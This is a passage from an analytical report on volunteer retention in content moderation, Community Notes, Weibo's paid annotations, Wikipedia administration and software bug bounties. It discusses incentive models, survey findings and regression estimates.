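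Voting and editing on Stack Overflow are the well-recorded activities closest to flagging, but both are easier on the volunteer. A vote takes one click, and most of the posts that editors correct are just badly written. A flagger may have to read threats or abuse, so she probably needs a larger non-credit benefit to continue once the badges run out. After their last badge, 63% of voters carried on unchanged, but the share is likely to be lower among flaggers who go looking for such material.

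Flagging badges would allow a closer comparison. Server Fault, for example, could check how many users who earned its badge for 500 helpful flags were still flagging a year later. It would also need to check whether those who had stopped flagging were still answering questions, since Bregolin's editors stopped editing but kept answering.

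## Dropout in Community Notes and Weibo Annotations

X publishes the notes and ratings from Community Notes, so researchers can follow individual volunteers from their first note to their last. Writing a note takes more work than flagging a post, because the writer has to find sources and explain what is wrong, but both are meant to protect other readers. Weibo, one of the Chinese sites Ji discussed, runs a similar program called Weibo Annotations and began paying the program's writers in 2025.

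### From joining to publication

New volunteers on Community Notes have to rate other people's notes before they can write their own. Twitter (now X) explained in 2022 that newcomers start with a "Rating Impact" of zero and can write once it reaches five. The score rises when their ratings match the status a note eventually gets, and Social Media Today quotes the platform's warning that it falls when they rate a note the opposite way. The rule first applied only to newcomers, but Twitter extended it to existing volunteers because it had improved the average note so much, according to the announcement quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*.

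Writers also have a "Writing Impact" score, which rises when raters find their notes helpful. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a writer loses the right to submit notes if at least three of her last five end up with the status "Not Helpful". Both scores are credits that mainly let volunteers do more unpaid work.

X says that its staff can't edit notes, and software decides which ones to show. It counts a rating of "Helpful" as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0, then fits a formula to all the ratings:

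predicted rating = μ + h + i + f × g

Here μ is a constant for the whole site, h is how generous the rater usually is, f is the rater's viewpoint, and g is the note's slant. The product of f and g is high when a note suits the rater's side. After these terms are accounted for, i measures the note's appeal to people of any viewpoint. In the version that Alimohammadi and colleagues describe, X shows a note if i is at least 0.4 and marks it Not Helpful if i is below −0.05. Most notes fall between these limits or never get enough ratings.

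Suppose μ is 0.2, h is zero for everyone, and 80% of raters have a viewpoint of 1 while the other 20% have −1. A partisan note with i = 0.25 and g = 0.45 gets 0.9 from the majority and 0 from the minority, an average of 0.72. A neutral note with i = 0.45 and g = 0 gets 0.65 from everyone. X shows only the neutral note, although the partisan one has the higher average.

A writer's success thus depends on strangers who usually disagree with one another. Only about 10% of notes are ever shown to ordinary users.

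### How long writers stay

In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford measured how long writers stay. They have since extended the analysis to 2,750,917 notes written up to June 2026. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later. The share fell to 34% and then 31% in the cohorts that followed. A writer who stops for months still counts as active if she writes at least one note in the same half of the next year.

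Writers who have stayed for a while leave at a lower rate than new ones. In the paper's earlier version, 46% of those who started in the first half of 2023 were active one year later and 29% two years later. At the first year's rate of leaving, only 21% would have remained after two years. As with the casual and committed reviewers in the earlier example, this doesn't show that any individual became less likely to leave.

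Newcomers have also become less likely to write a second note. Mantzarlis reported in Indicator, a news site, that 67% of those who started in January 2024 wrote again within four months, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025.

So far, this turnover has done less damage than you would expect from the percentages. The top 1% of writers produced 36% of helpful notes, so the program depends mostly on a small group. While X was opening the program to more countries, new writers also replaced those who left, and about 40,000 people a month wrote notes in the second half of 2024. But users everywhere can now join, so X can no longer find more recruits by adding countries. According to Mantzarlis, the number of monthly writers mostly declined during 2025.

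Some of these writers stopped because they lost the right to submit notes, and in the data they look the same as writers who lost interest.

### Writers who just missed publication

Writers may leave because hardly anybody sees their notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested this with a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it. A note that scores 0.41 should be about as good as one that scores 0.38, but X is much more likely to have shown the higher-scoring note. Comparing all writers whose first note was shown with everyone else wouldn't settle the question, because successful writers are probably more skilled and committed to begin with.

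The sample was drawn from 105,375 first notes and included only those that scored within 0.065 of the 0.4 cutoff. Using final scores caused a problem because scores change as ratings come in, so X may have shown a note for a while even if it ended up below the cutoff. Fewer than half of the notes that finished between 0.35 and 0.38 had ever been public, compared with more than 90% of those between 0.40 and 0.42.

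X keeps a public note visible until its score falls to 0.39, so 78% of notes that finished between 0.39 and the 0.40 cutoff had been public. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues therefore excluded all notes within 0.01 of the cutoff, leaving 9,999.

They then fitted a line to the notes on each side of the 0.4 cutoff and measured how much the share of writers who went on to write a second note jumped there. Crossing the cutoff makes publication more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so they had to scale this jump up. Suppose crossing it raises the share of notes that were ever public from 45% to 95%, and the share of writers who return by 5 percentage points. Crossing changed the status of only half of the notes, so publication itself must have raised the chance of returning by 5 / 0.5, or 10 points.

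The actual estimate was 9.6 percentage points, from a base of about 69%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −3.3 to 23.5 points, so the data are consistent with a large benefit, no benefit or slight harm. A simpler regression gave 3.3 points, which was also not statistically significant.

As a check, they looked for jumps at scores where nothing happens. Without the scaling, the jump at the real cutoff was 5.0 points, compared with −2.0 at 0.30, −1.9 at 0.35 and 3.2 at 0.45. The real cutoff produced the largest jump, which is mildly encouraging, but none of the four was significant.

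The paper's earlier version reported a clearer effect of about 5 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 10.1. That analysis counted every note that finished below 0.4 as unpublished, even though X had shown many of those between 0.39 and 0.40. The newer method is better, and it gives weaker evidence that publication keeps writers contributing.

If publication does help keep writers contributing, it probably does so by motivating them rather than through the rules on who may write. A note scoring just below 0.4 is far above the score at which X marks it Not Helpful, so narrowly missing publication doesn't bring a writer closer to losing the right to write notes.

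Even an effect of 9.6 points would explain little of the fall in retention. Mantzarlis reported that the share of notes X published fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. If publishing a first note makes its writer 9.6 points more likely to return, a drop of 4.9 points in the chance of publication should lower the overall return rate by only about half a point, or by 1.2 points at the top of the confidence interval. Over roughly the same period, the four-month return rate fell by 13 points. Repeated failure may discourage writers far more than a single failure, an effect this method can't detect. The keenest volunteers may also have joined first.

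A brief outage in May 2025 provided a cruder test. Notes were not visible anywhere on X, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Zhang and Zhu found a similar fall after Chinese Wikipedia was blocked, but it was in how much the remaining editors wrote, not in how many people took part.

More than half the usual number of contributors stayed active during the outage, even though notes weren't being displayed. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues can't tell whether these people didn't care or hadn't noticed that the notes were gone. Some of those who stopped may have still been motivated but used to rating only the notes they came across. The outage caused a brief fall in activity but was too short to show whether anyone would have quit for good.

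### Raters who avoid hard or divisive notes

A note can't appear until enough people rate it, and raters can choose which notes to look at. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) suspected raters choose easy ones. For *The Laziness of the Crowd*, they collected about 2,250 vaccine-related posts from 18 months of Community Notes data and asked 382 survey participants how hard the claims would be to check. The harder a claim seemed, the less likely it was to get a public note.

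Wack and colleagues conclude that raters avoid the mental effort of judging plausible falsehoods. They also think raters are strongly tempted to free ride, because one experienced rater is almost as useful to the software as another. Volunteers have set up leaderboards for writers but not for raters, and nobody gets extra recognition for rating a difficult note. In Ji's terms, the effort of rating (c_r) varies from note to note, but the reward (r) does not rise with it.

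The study compares claims, so it doesn't directly show raters skipping difficult notes after reading them. If its explanation is right, a site could keep all its raters and still fail to correct the claims most likely to fool people, because raters who find hard notes too much trouble can turn to the many easy ones instead of quitting.

Rating Impact may give raters another reason to be selective. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after X introduced it in September 2022. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and whether a note suited their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Across all raters, the share who leaned toward the minority viewpoint fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

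They explain this with a model in which a rater balances her own opinion against the penalty for disagreeing with the final result:

rating = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected consensus

If ρ is 0.6, a rater who thinks a note deserves 1 but expects the consensus to be 0 rates it 0.6. On divisive topics, the penalty has more weight, which lowers ρ and moves her rating further from what she believes.

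Other changes that autumn could have affected raters. X began to show notes to the public under posts in November 2022 and was admitting many more volunteers. People may have rated less along party lines because their ratings now affected what the public saw, rather than because they wanted points. Alimohammadi and colleagues call their comparison of controversial and other topics descriptive.

If this explanation is right, credits can do harm even while they still work as an incentive. This can't happen in Ji's model because every honest flag earns its credits. When credits depend on agreement with a majority, a reviewer who wants them can report what she thinks others will say, instead of continuing to report honestly or quitting.

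### AI note writers

In July 2025, X began letting people use AI to write notes. According to Tech Edition (2025), the AI writers could at first write notes only on posts where users had requested one, and they had to earn the right to write, as people do. They can't rate notes, so human volunteers still decide which ones appear.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a think tank, gives the most detailed figures. From September 2025 to March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. Seven of the AI accounts wrote more than 2,000 notes each, while only one human writer passed 1,000.

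The AI share of public notes then rose quickly. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X, according to Indicator. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers".

In the simple public-goods model, free help from software leads volunteers to cut their own work by nearly the same amount. This had not happened by March 2026. People wrote about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month throughout the seven months, and the R Street Institute concluded that AI was adding to their work rather than replacing it. Warm glow could explain this because it weakens the effect the model predicts.

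However, these figures end before AI accounts' share of visible notes reached half. The total can also stay steady while many writers quit and new ones replace them. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues observe that the number of published notes written by people remains far below its peak. They also cite a 2026 study by Zhou and Hou in which engagement with Community Notes fell after X introduced Grok, a chatbot that users can ask to check a post. Readers who can get an answer from Grok in seconds have less reason to wait for a volunteer's note.

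When AI writers were new, Mantzarlis worried instead that, because they can produce any number of notes, they would lengthen the queue for ratings and leave even more human writers unpublished. The R Street Institute's figures suggest that this was a minor problem at first. AI notes needed 304 ratings for each one that X published, while human notes needed 908. On those figures, AI notes took up only about 5% of all ratings but made up 14% of published notes. The burden may be much larger now that AI accounts write so many more notes.

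### Weibo starts paying

Weibo's volunteers also write corrections that appear with misleading posts, but the company, rather than other volunteers, decides which to approve. In *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when Weibo began paying for these corrections.

Since May 7, 2025, Weibo volunteers can earn 5 to 50 yuan (roughly $0.70 to $7) for an approved annotation. The amount depends on how misleading the original post was, how far it had spread, and how prompt and useful the correction is. Weibo pays each account for at most three annotations a day, and pays only for the first approved annotation on a post. It can also transfer any advertising money the misleading post made to the volunteer.

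Lin and colleagues collected 42,853 annotations written between August 2023 and July 2026. To estimate the effect of the payments, they fitted a statistical model to the 90 days before the change, allowing for a steady trend and differences between days of the week. They then compared the model's projection for the next 90 days with what happened.

| Daily average | Before | After | Projected without payments | Difference from projection |
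|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active contributors | 12.4 | 37.7 | 22.1 | +71% |
| New contributors | 6.2 | 16.7 | 10.0 | +68% |
| Annotations | 17.0 | 76.6 | 32.0 | +140% |
| Annotations on display | 2.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 | −17% |

The projection assumes that annotations would have nearly doubled without payments because they were already increasing. If that growth was about to slow, the payments had a larger effect than the table shows. Lin and colleagues also repeated the analysis for 19 earlier dates on which nothing had changed, and found no increase as large in annotations or active contributors.

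Part of the increase soon faded. A second model separates the initial jump from the later trend. At its estimated rate of decline, about two-thirds of the jump in active contributors would have disappeared within 90 days, along with nearly all of the jump in new contributors. The number of annotations did not clearly decline, so the people who stayed must have been writing more.

The extra work had no clear benefit for readers. About 17% fewer annotations were on display than projected, but the 90% interval runs from −38% to +19%, so there may have been no difference. Lin and colleagues could see only the annotations on display when they collected the data, not all that Weibo had approved. The average quality of annotations, as scored by a language model, was almost exactly as projected.

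Of the 9,917 contributing accounts, 78.7% appeared only once, while the most active tenth wrote 76.2% of the annotations. But some of the apparent one-time contributors may have written more than one annotation, because Lin and colleagues searched only for public posts with a particular hashtag or similar markers. In the three months before the payments, they found an average of 17 annotations a day, while Weibo said it received about 200. If the payments made people more likely to use the hashtag, the true increase in annotations was also smaller than the measured one.

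### What Weibo's writers said

Lin and colleagues also interviewed 15 contributors in November and December 2025. The contributors mentioned helping others judge disputed information, keeping up a public image and earning "a little pocket money". One estimated that an annotation took at least three to five times as long as an ordinary post. The pay depends on the misleading post and the value of the correction, but not directly on the hours a volunteer spends.

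Many contributors found Weibo's decisions hard to predict. One compared submitting an annotation to "buying a lottery ticket", and another complained that there was no archive of past submissions. One contributor who had access to customer support learned why an annotation of his had failed and then changed which posts he worked on, but most of the others had no such explanation.

On average, 63% of the comments on the most popular annotations were abusive, compared with 9% on the least popular. One man said that thousands of hostile comments had followed an annotation he refused to remove. Reaching more readers may therefore increase a volunteer's non-credit benefit while also exposing her to much more abuse.

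The researchers recruited people through Weibo's page for the program, so they probably heard from few who had quit. The interviews identify reasons somebody might stop, but they can't show which reason made most people stop.

### How the records fit the theories

Both programs have many brief visitors and a small, busy core, which is consistent with ill-matched newcomers leaving early but also with Ji's mechanism.

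The payments on Weibo did not crowd out volunteers overall. Subtracting new contributors from active ones leaves about 6 returning contributors per day before the change and 21 per day afterward, compared with a projected 12. Some of the 21 had joined only after the payments began, so a few long-standing volunteers may still have lost interest. But there is no sign of the sharp fall in contributions that followed small payments on the Beijing review site. Bénabou and Tirole's theory allows for both results, depending on the size of the reward and how much people care about their image.

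Credit inflation should discourage both newcomers and veterans. Scores on Community Notes have not obviously lost value, although retention has fallen from one cohort of newcomers to the next, as it might under credit inflation. A Rating Impact of five still lets a contributor write notes, no matter how many others have reached it. Publication has become scarcer, but the calculation above suggests that this explains little of the decline.

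Something closer to inflation may have happened on Weibo, even though it pays in cash. When Lin and colleagues collected the data, about 14% of the annotations written before the payments were on display, compared with 7% of those written in the 90 days afterward. If approvals fell in the same way, each annotation became less likely to earn anything. Because only the first approved annotation on a post earns money, each additional competitor also reduces everyone else's chances. This could explain why the initial rush faded, but so could the novelty wearing off or the work proving harder than people had expected.

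Each program also has something like a reward cap. Community Notes volunteers who rate only to unlock writing should rate less once they reach the required Rating Impact score of five, and X's public data might show whether they do. Weibo pays for only three annotations a day, but this limit gives volunteers no reason to quit, because they can earn the full amount again the next day.

Neither record isolates the effect of diminishing credits, because neither platform gave similar people different rewards for their later contributions. On X, the comparison around the cutoff covers only a writer's first note. Publication also brings her readers and recognition along with a higher score, so even a precise estimate wouldn't show how much she values the score. Weibo introduced cash for everyone on the same day. Under its published rules, a volunteer is paid for her hundredth annotation on the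 same terms as for her first, so if she quits then, she may be tired of the work or the abuse, but her pay hasn't shrunk because of how much she has written.

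## What moderators and flaggers say about why they stop

Activity logs show when a volunteer stopped but seldom why, so some researchers have asked volunteers directly. Most of those they reached are standing moderators, who talk mainly about time, conflict and exhaustion. Casual flaggers, who are closer to the reviewer in Ji's model, complain more about being ignored.

### Moderators who quit

For *Why do volunteer content moderators quit?* (2022), Schöpke-Gonzalez, Atreja and colleagues surveyed volunteer moderators of Facebook Groups and Reddit communities. They traced moderators' distress to struggles with other moderators, harmful behavior by the leaders of moderation teams, and too little time, and found that this distress was related to the reasons moderators gave for quitting. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), the two main reasons in the survey were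 lack of time and struggles with fellow moderators.

A university summary, *Volunteer content moderators are likely to experience burnout, new study suggests* (2023), adds daily exposure to toxic behavior as a cause of burnout. It also quotes the researchers comparing moderators to crisis hotline volunteers. But the link between distress and quitting doesn't show which came first. A moderator who is already exhausted may get into more arguments with her colleagues.

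Shrinking rewards are not among the main reasons for stopping in these findings, but Facebook and Reddit moderators rarely earn credits for moderating. The result would count against Ji only if the moderators had rewards to lose and the survey let them give lost rewards as a reason.

For *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026), Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues studied Wikipedia's administrators, the trusted editors who can delete pages and block users. They invited all 1,285 administrators of six language editions to take a survey in late 2024, and 805 answered at least part of it. They also interviewed five current and seven former administrators.

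The former administrators gave three main reasons for leaving. Some had lost their free time when their lives changed, and some had clashed with editors or other administrators. Others had burned out because they felt they had to do administrative work instead of the tasks they enjoyed. One administrator from the French edition had believed for months that they were doing too little, and decided it would be irresponsible to stay.

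Ji's model cannot account for this last reason, because a reviewer in the model can always do less. Suppose a volunteer gets 5 units of value from each of her first two hours of work a week and 2 from each hour after that, but gives up 3 units for every hour she works. If she can choose her hours, she works two and comes out 4 units ahead. If her role requires ten, she ends up 4 units behind and is better off quitting. The same person would remain an occasional flagger but resign as a moderator.

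Among current administrators, 95.8% reported conflict, so conflict alone can't explain who leaves. Although 68.7% reported abuse or harassment, 86.9% said they rarely or never considered quitting.

Recruitment may be a bigger problem for Wikipedia than departures. Of the 21 editions with the most active administrators, 14 had fewer in 2025 than in 2018. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues found that departures had stayed fairly steady, and that in 10 of the 14 editions, too few new administrators had joined to replace those who left. They also surveyed 2,244 editors who were eligible for the role but had not applied. Among those with little interest in it, 66.2% preferred to concentrate on editing, 54.7% thought the work would take too much time and 34.7% worried about conflict. The time demands and conflict that make some administrators leave thus also discourage others from applying.

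Teenage moderators on Discord, a chat platform, gave similar answers in *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025). They most often mentioned the difficulty of balancing moderation with the rest of their lives, followed by harmful content. Some senior moderators had found a better balance by moving into higher-level roles that took less time, whereas promotion on Wikipedia usually brings more work.

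### Burnout on independent networks

IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, surveys people who run communities on independent networks such as Mastodon. Its *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2026) covers 184 services with 290 moderators between them. Fewer people than that responded to the survey, and 110 of them answered the question about their roles.

One in five respondents reported trauma or burnout, the same share as in 2023. Nearly half (45%) combine at least three roles, such as moderating, running the server and handling legal matters. In IFTAS's *Behind the Numbers*, one moderator says, "If I disappear for a week, everything piles up."

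These volunteers get little support. Half the respondents belong to a team of two or more moderators, but two-thirds of those teams have no formal agreement about who does what. More than 40% have no formal guidance for moderators. Only 8% of services pay their moderators, usually from leftover donations.

Despite the burnout, respondents ranked resources for moderators' well-being only eighth out of ten types of help. Guidance on regulations came first, followed by guidance on moderation. Spam detection came first on a separate list of tools and services. Respondents seem to want easier work more than help coping with it. Neither list included rewards for moderators, so the rankings don't show how much respondents would have valued them.

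IFTAS's *The 2026 Social Web Operations Survey is Open* (2026) describes a significant drop in retention among people with three to six years' experience. But the survey is conducted anew each year and doesn't follow individuals. Mastodon grew rapidly after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and anyone who became a moderator then had just under three years' experience when the 2025 survey closed that September. A large number of these newcomers would reduce the share of moderators with three to six years' experience even if nobody quit.

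More worryingly, the share of moderators who had started that year fell from 18.4% in 2024 to 8.6% in 2025. Here too, different people may have answered each time. If the fall is real, these networks, like the large Wikipedias, have too few new people to replace those who leave.

### What flaggers think happens to their reports

Zhang and colleagues recruited their 25 flaggers through Twitter, the neighborhood network Nextdoor and the classified-ads site Craigslist. Each participant received $20 and had flagged at least one post in the month before the interview.

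Participants mostly relied on their own sense of right and wrong, and few consulted the platform's rules. More than half thought every user had a responsibility to flag bad content. One compared flagging to picking up plastic bottles in the street. Some wanted to protect children or friends. Others flagged because a friend had asked them to, and one man said he might do so without looking at the post.

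Participants had very different ideas about what happened after they flagged a post. A few were sure that software made all the decisions, but most thought people were involved at some stage. When a post disappeared from their own feeds, three assumed the platform had removed it. Another participant "liked" offensive posts, hoping they would go viral and attract more flags, which could easily spread the harm he wanted to stop.

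Unanswered flags and broken promises discouraged many of them. Some said they were less likely to flag again after platforms promised action but the post was still there a week or more later. One had become selective about what to flag because platforms so often ignored flags. Another did not report a post that accused a sexual assault victim of lying, because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion.

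Zhang and colleagues write that some participants came to see flagging as a "smokescreen" and stopped altogether. But every participant had flagged something within the past month, so these people had stopped for a few weeks at most. It is unclear from the interviews whether they had quit for good or only paused.

We can add their frustration to the model by splitting the non-credit benefit of a flag into two parts:

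b = a + π × s

Here a is the satisfaction of objecting, whatever the result, s is the extra satisfaction if the platform removes the content, and π is how likely the flagger thinks removal is. Suppose a is 1, s is 4 and the burden of each flag is 3. She continues without credits as long as π is above 50%. If the platform removes 60% of what she flags, but she mainly notices the posts that stay up and puts π at 30%, b = a + πs is only 2.2 and she stops. Accurate feedback would raise b to 3.4 and keep her flagging. If the platform removes only 30%, accurate feedback would leave b at 2.2 and she would still stop.

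Some people keep reporting even when they expect little to happen. Zhong, Nair and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 YouTube creators about hate and harassment for *The Report Button is Just for Decoration*. The creators reported abusive content but did not find reporting useful, and they relied more on tools for moderating their own channels and on help from other creators. Zhong and colleagues note that even ineffective reporting can be cathartic. In the formula, this corresponds to an a large enough to make up for a low π.

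Zhang and colleagues also asked about a possible reward, a "super-flagger" status that would give some users' reports priority. Most participants favored some kind of priority, but they disagreed about who deserved it. Some suggested people with a good record of flagging, and others suggested celebrities. Those who objected thought the platform should treat all users equally.

Such a status would be a valuable credit for people who want harmful posts removed, because it would get their flags reviewed sooner. It would also be vulnerable to the inflation Ji describes, since no one's flags would be reviewed sooner if every flagger had priority.

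### Sorting the reasons

In the model, a reviewer may stop because the work becomes more burdensome, she gets less out of it apart from credits, or her credits lose value. Most of the reasons moderators and flaggers give are of the first two kinds.

| Stated reason or complaint | Who gave it | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Facebook, Reddit and Wikipedia moderators | Higher cost |
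| Conflict with colleagues or users | Facebook, Reddit and Wikipedia moderators | Higher cost, and less enjoyment of the community |
| Harmful behavior by team leaders | Facebook and Reddit moderators | Higher cost |
| Duties replace enjoyable tasks | Former Wikipedia administrators | Higher cost and lower non-credit benefit |
| Distressing content | Moderators on several platforms | Higher cost |
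| No reply or no action | Casual flaggers | Lower non-credit benefit |
| Credits worth less | Not a main reason in any group | Lower credit value |

Only the distressing content corresponds to the exposure cost c_p in Ji's model. People who test AI systems for harmful outputs can also be distressed by what they see. Conflict with colleagues is missing from the model because its reviewer works alone. The complaints about silence resemble those of Weibo's writers, who also found it hard to learn why the platform had rejected their work.

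A site's response should depend on why people stop. More generous credits might compensate a flagger for a little extra effort, but they wouldn't stop a team leader from bullying people, and they would do little for a moderator who has just had a child and has no free evenings.

### Why these answers don't settle the question

People who have left completely are the hardest to reach. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues first approached former administrators who still edited Wikipedia or attended its events. They then tried others, but nobody who had become completely inactive replied. They also excluded people banned from Wikipedia. The seven people they interviewed had given up the administrator role but not necessarily Wikipedia. People who felt used or bored may have had different reasons for stopping.

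Surveys of current volunteers have a similar problem, since those close to quitting may not bother to answer. In the administrator survey, 86.9% of those who answered the question about quitting said they rarely or never considered it. If all 805 respondents answered that question, and none of the 480 administrators who didn't respond would have said the same, the share among all 1,285 would be 54%. This is an extreme assumption, but it shows how much nonresponse can skew a result even when almost two-thirds of people respond.

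An honest answer can also leave out part of the cause. Take a flagger on the earlier schedule of 30 ln n, who gets satisfaction worth 2 from each flag and spends 3 units of effort on it. After 20 flags, the next one adds a reward of about 1.5, so she continues. Then she starts a demanding job, which raises the effort per flag to 4. She stops and truthfully says she no longer has time. With a steady reward of 3 per flag, she would have continued despite the job. Her explanation omits the gradual decline in rewards that had made her likely to quit.

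People may also be reluctant to admit that they care about status. Wikipedia's administrators emphasize pride in their work and contributing to the community more than recognition from their peers. They may well mean it, but Bénabou and Tirole's theory implies that people who want to appear public-spirited, even to themselves, have reason to play down any interest in rewards. On Stack Overflow, the share of winners who changed their voting around the top badge was larger than the share of surveyed users who chose badges as a motivation. The two groups are too different to compare directly, but the gap is what we would expect if some people understate how much badges matter to them.

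The lack of complaints about shrinking credits is weak evidence against Ji, because standing moderators rarely earn credits and would have little to say about them whether or not Ji is right. The same applies to the casual flaggers, who mostly discussed Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, where users don't collect points for valid flags. To learn whether shrinking credits drive people away, researchers would have to ask former members of a scheme that awarded credits why they stopped, and compare their answers with the credits they were earning at the time.

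## Bounties and crowdsourced red-teaming

Credit inflation can't affect cash bounties, and programs often pay more for later finds than for early ones. Bounty hunters still switch programs, largely because the remaining flaws become harder to find. The longest records come from software security, where companies paid outsiders to find flaws long before AI developers did.

### Why bug hunters move on

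Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analyzed the rewards that 35 public programs on HackerOne had paid by February 2016. Their model follows one researcher in one program. Let k be the number of flaws she has already found there, P_k her chance of finding another, and R_k what the next one pays. In the simplest version, each find multiplies her chance by β, which is less than 1, and the pay by Λ:

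P_(k+1) = β × P_k

R_(k+1) = Λ × R_k

expected payoff = P_k × R_k

Suppose the first find is certain and pays $1,000, β is 0.6 and Λ is 1.3.

| Flaws already found | Chance of another | Pay for the next | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 60% | $1,300 | $780 |
| 2 | 36% | $1,690 | $608 |
| 3 | 22% | $2,197 | $475 |
| 4 | 13% | $2,856 | $370 |

If each search takes time worth $400, she stops after four finds, even though the fifth would pay almost three times as much as the first. To keep her expected payoff steady, the program would have to raise the pay by two-thirds after every find.

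In Ji's model, a reviewer stops because the value of each credit, u, has fallen. In a bounty program, the money keeps its value, but she becomes less likely to earn it. In Ji's formula, this is a fall in p, the share of violations among the items she checks. A program that has run out of easy flaws therefore needs different searchers or something new for them to search, whereas a site whose credits have become worthless needs better rewards.

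The HackerOne data show a gentler decline than the example. Within one program, a researcher's total earnings grew roughly as k^1.40, so later finds paid more than earlier ones, but the number of researchers who reached a kth find fell as k^−1.85. By the tenth find, total earnings were about 25 times what the first had paid, but only 1.4% as many researchers got that far, so the product of the two fell to about a third of its starting value. Across all 35 programs combined, the exponents were 1.24 and −1.05, so the product rose slightly. Researchers therefore did better by spreading their work over many programs.

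The falling frequency may reflect lost interest as well as difficulty. A researcher who got bored after three finds looks the same in these records as one who searched for weeks without finding a fourth, and Maillart and colleagues had no data on time spent searching. Some researchers also kept going much longer than the simple model predicts. The share with more than x finds in a program fell as x^−1.63, so about a third of those with more than ten went on to pass twenty, whereas hardly anyone would in the example above. As with the falling quit rates discussed earlier, the most capable and committed people probably make up a growing share of those who remain.

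The rate of discoveries in a program fell with the program's age t, roughly as t^−0.4. A program that received 20 valid reports in its first week would get about 8 in its tenth and 4 in its fifty-second. Twitter's program was one of the exceptions, and its rate stayed almost constant. Competition seems to explain part of the decline. For each new program that opened in a given month, existing programs received about 1.2 fewer reports each, after allowing for their age, popularity and average payment.

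Maillart and colleagues advise bounty programs to recruit new researchers rather than try harder to keep those who have already done well, because each person brings different skills and soon finds the flaws those skills can reveal. They also suggest drawing attention to major software releases, since new code probably contains new flaws. A program that follows this advice could lose most of its researchers every year and still work well.

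### When Google raised its rewards

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines a sudden change in pay, whereas Maillart and colleagues could only observe programs as they were. In July 2024, Google more than tripled the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive products, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010, and left rewards for the least sensitive products unchanged. The study, most of whose authors work at Google, compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July onward. In that time, 487 researchers found 957 flaws.

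The program received about 13 more flaws a month after the increase, a rise of 37%. But the number might have been growing anyway, so Wang and colleagues also tested for a jump in July 2024. They estimated 10 extra flaws a month (95% confidence interval −8 to 28), so we can't be sure that the money increased the total.

The evidence for high-value flaws is clearer. Wang and colleagues calculated elasticities, meaning the percentage change in the number of flaws found divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 would mean that the number of flaws found increased in proportion to pay.

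| Type of flaw | Extra finds per month | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 (most sensitive products) | 3.0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| Reports of exceptional merit | 3.2 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| High or critical severity | 5.5 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |

The categories overlap. Tier 0 finds are rare, so the interval around 7.24 is wide. For high-severity flaws, the average payment more than tripled, but finds rose by only 55%. Two other Google programs, which kept their rewards the same, showed no significant change in any type of flaw.

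Researchers who had reported flaws to Google before the increase supplied a larger share of the Tier 0 and high-merit finds than veterans had in earlier periods. The number of first-time reporters per month hardly changed, but a small group of them found far more than newcomers usually do.

Wang and colleagues suggest two kinds of researcher. Incidental researchers come across a flaw while using a product for something else. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying them more changes little. Professionals search for flaws as a job and go where it pays best. Ji's model makes a similar distinction between users who would read the comments anyway and those who read only to find violations.

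The veterans' response supports Ji's premise that rewards matter to people who search on purpose. They could evidently find more valuable flaws than they had been reporting, and better pay seems to have made the search worthwhile. The theory predicts no crowding out when rewards are large, and there was no sign of it. But six months is too short to show whether the new recruits stayed, and some may have come from other companies' programs, which would then have lost the work Google gained.

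### Reports that cost almost nothing to write

Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in 2024 partly because AI tools began to change bounty programs the following year. The change affected curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that its bounty program was receiving three or four reports a week in September 2025, and that a team of seven maintainers judged them.

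The curl project stopped paying bounties on February 1, 2026. By then, many of the reports it received came from AI tools and described flaws that did not exist. The share that curl could confirm had fallen from over 15% to under 5%, according to a Russian news report, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), so the team had to check more than twenty reports for each real flaw, up from fewer than seven.

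Reports kept coming after curl stopped paying for them, and they got better. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that invented flaws have practically disappeared since the spring. Instead, curl has received hundreds of mostly accurate reports, all written or researched with some help from AI. About ten reports arrived each day in late October, according to his newsletter *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026. That was a peak, but it was about twenty times the rate of a year earlier, when curl still paid.

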